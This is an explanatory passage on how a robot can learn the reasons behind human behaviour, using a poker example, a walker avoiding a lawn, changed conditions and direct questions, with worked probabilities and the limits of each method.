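In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards.

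A hand in which Alice had seen Bob's cards would let us tell the two explanations apart. Knowing that his cards were worse, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she was acting out of love. Seeing the cards rules out her belief about them as a possible cause of a fold, without changing her goal.

The same approach works for the walker and the lawn. Suppose a ban, a fence, a habit and a strong dislike of grass are equally likely explanations for a year of walking on the pavement. The council then removes any fence there was, and the walker knows it. A single walk across the grass would point to the fence, since the other three causes would still keep the walker off the grass. Five more walks on the pavement would instead lower the fence's probability from 0.25 to about 0.01 and raise the other three to about 0.33 each. Telling those three apart requires other changes, such as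 an unfamiliar starting point to test for habit.

Changed conditions can expose nearly every confounder in a log, provided that the right thing changes. A guest's departure can separate goals that had always occurred together, and a change in the weather can reveal that the person was acting on private information. When such changes happen by themselves, the user only has to wait, though it may take years. Staging them is quicker but more intrusive, and sometimes unacceptable, as it would be to hide a stop sign to find out whether a driver cares about stopping.

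The comparison fails if two causes change together. If the council removed the fence because it had lifted the ban, a walk across the grass wouldn't show whether the fence or the ban had kept the person off it. The comparison also fails if the person's wishes change in the meantime, or if they notice the experiment and start to perform for the robot. It still needs a normative assumption, because an Alice who wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always plays badly, would make the same moves in every hand as the Alice she appears to be.

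### Asking

By asking a question that takes a few seconds, a robot can learn what it couldn't from watching a thousand walks. Suppose it asks the walker why they keep to the pavement. If there is a fence, they mention it nine times in ten, and if there isn't, they mention one by mistake one time in twenty. If the robot starts from even odds, a single answer of "there's a fence" raises the probability of a fence to 0.95.

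Comparisons, like the passenger's choice between two rides, show what people want from the robot but little about why they want it. Someone who prefers the robot to stay on the pavement may be thinking of a ban, the mud or the neighbours, so the robot can't tell whether the preference still holds once the ground dries. An explanation from the person covers more new situations but is harder for a robot to interpret.

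Every question takes some of the user's attention, so the robot should ask only when the answer could change what it does. In the roadworks example, the robot would cross the lawn without asking and lose 12 points on average. If it first found out which penalty was right, it would cross when the penalty was 2 or 4 points and otherwise take the 14-point detour, for an average loss of 6.7. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the annoyance to the user amounts to less than 5.3 points. If the detour lost 40 points, the robot would cross whatever the answer, so it should not ask.

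Asking fails when people don't know the answer. People judge their own habits poorly, and many of the students in the driving simulator didn't recognise their own driving. Someone who wrongly believes that the gate is locked will sincerely say so. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research on people's failure to see their own biases. A robot can check some answers by looking for the fence or trying the gate. If the answer is about what the person wants, the robot can ask again on another day, with the questions in a different order, and stay unsure if the answers disagree.
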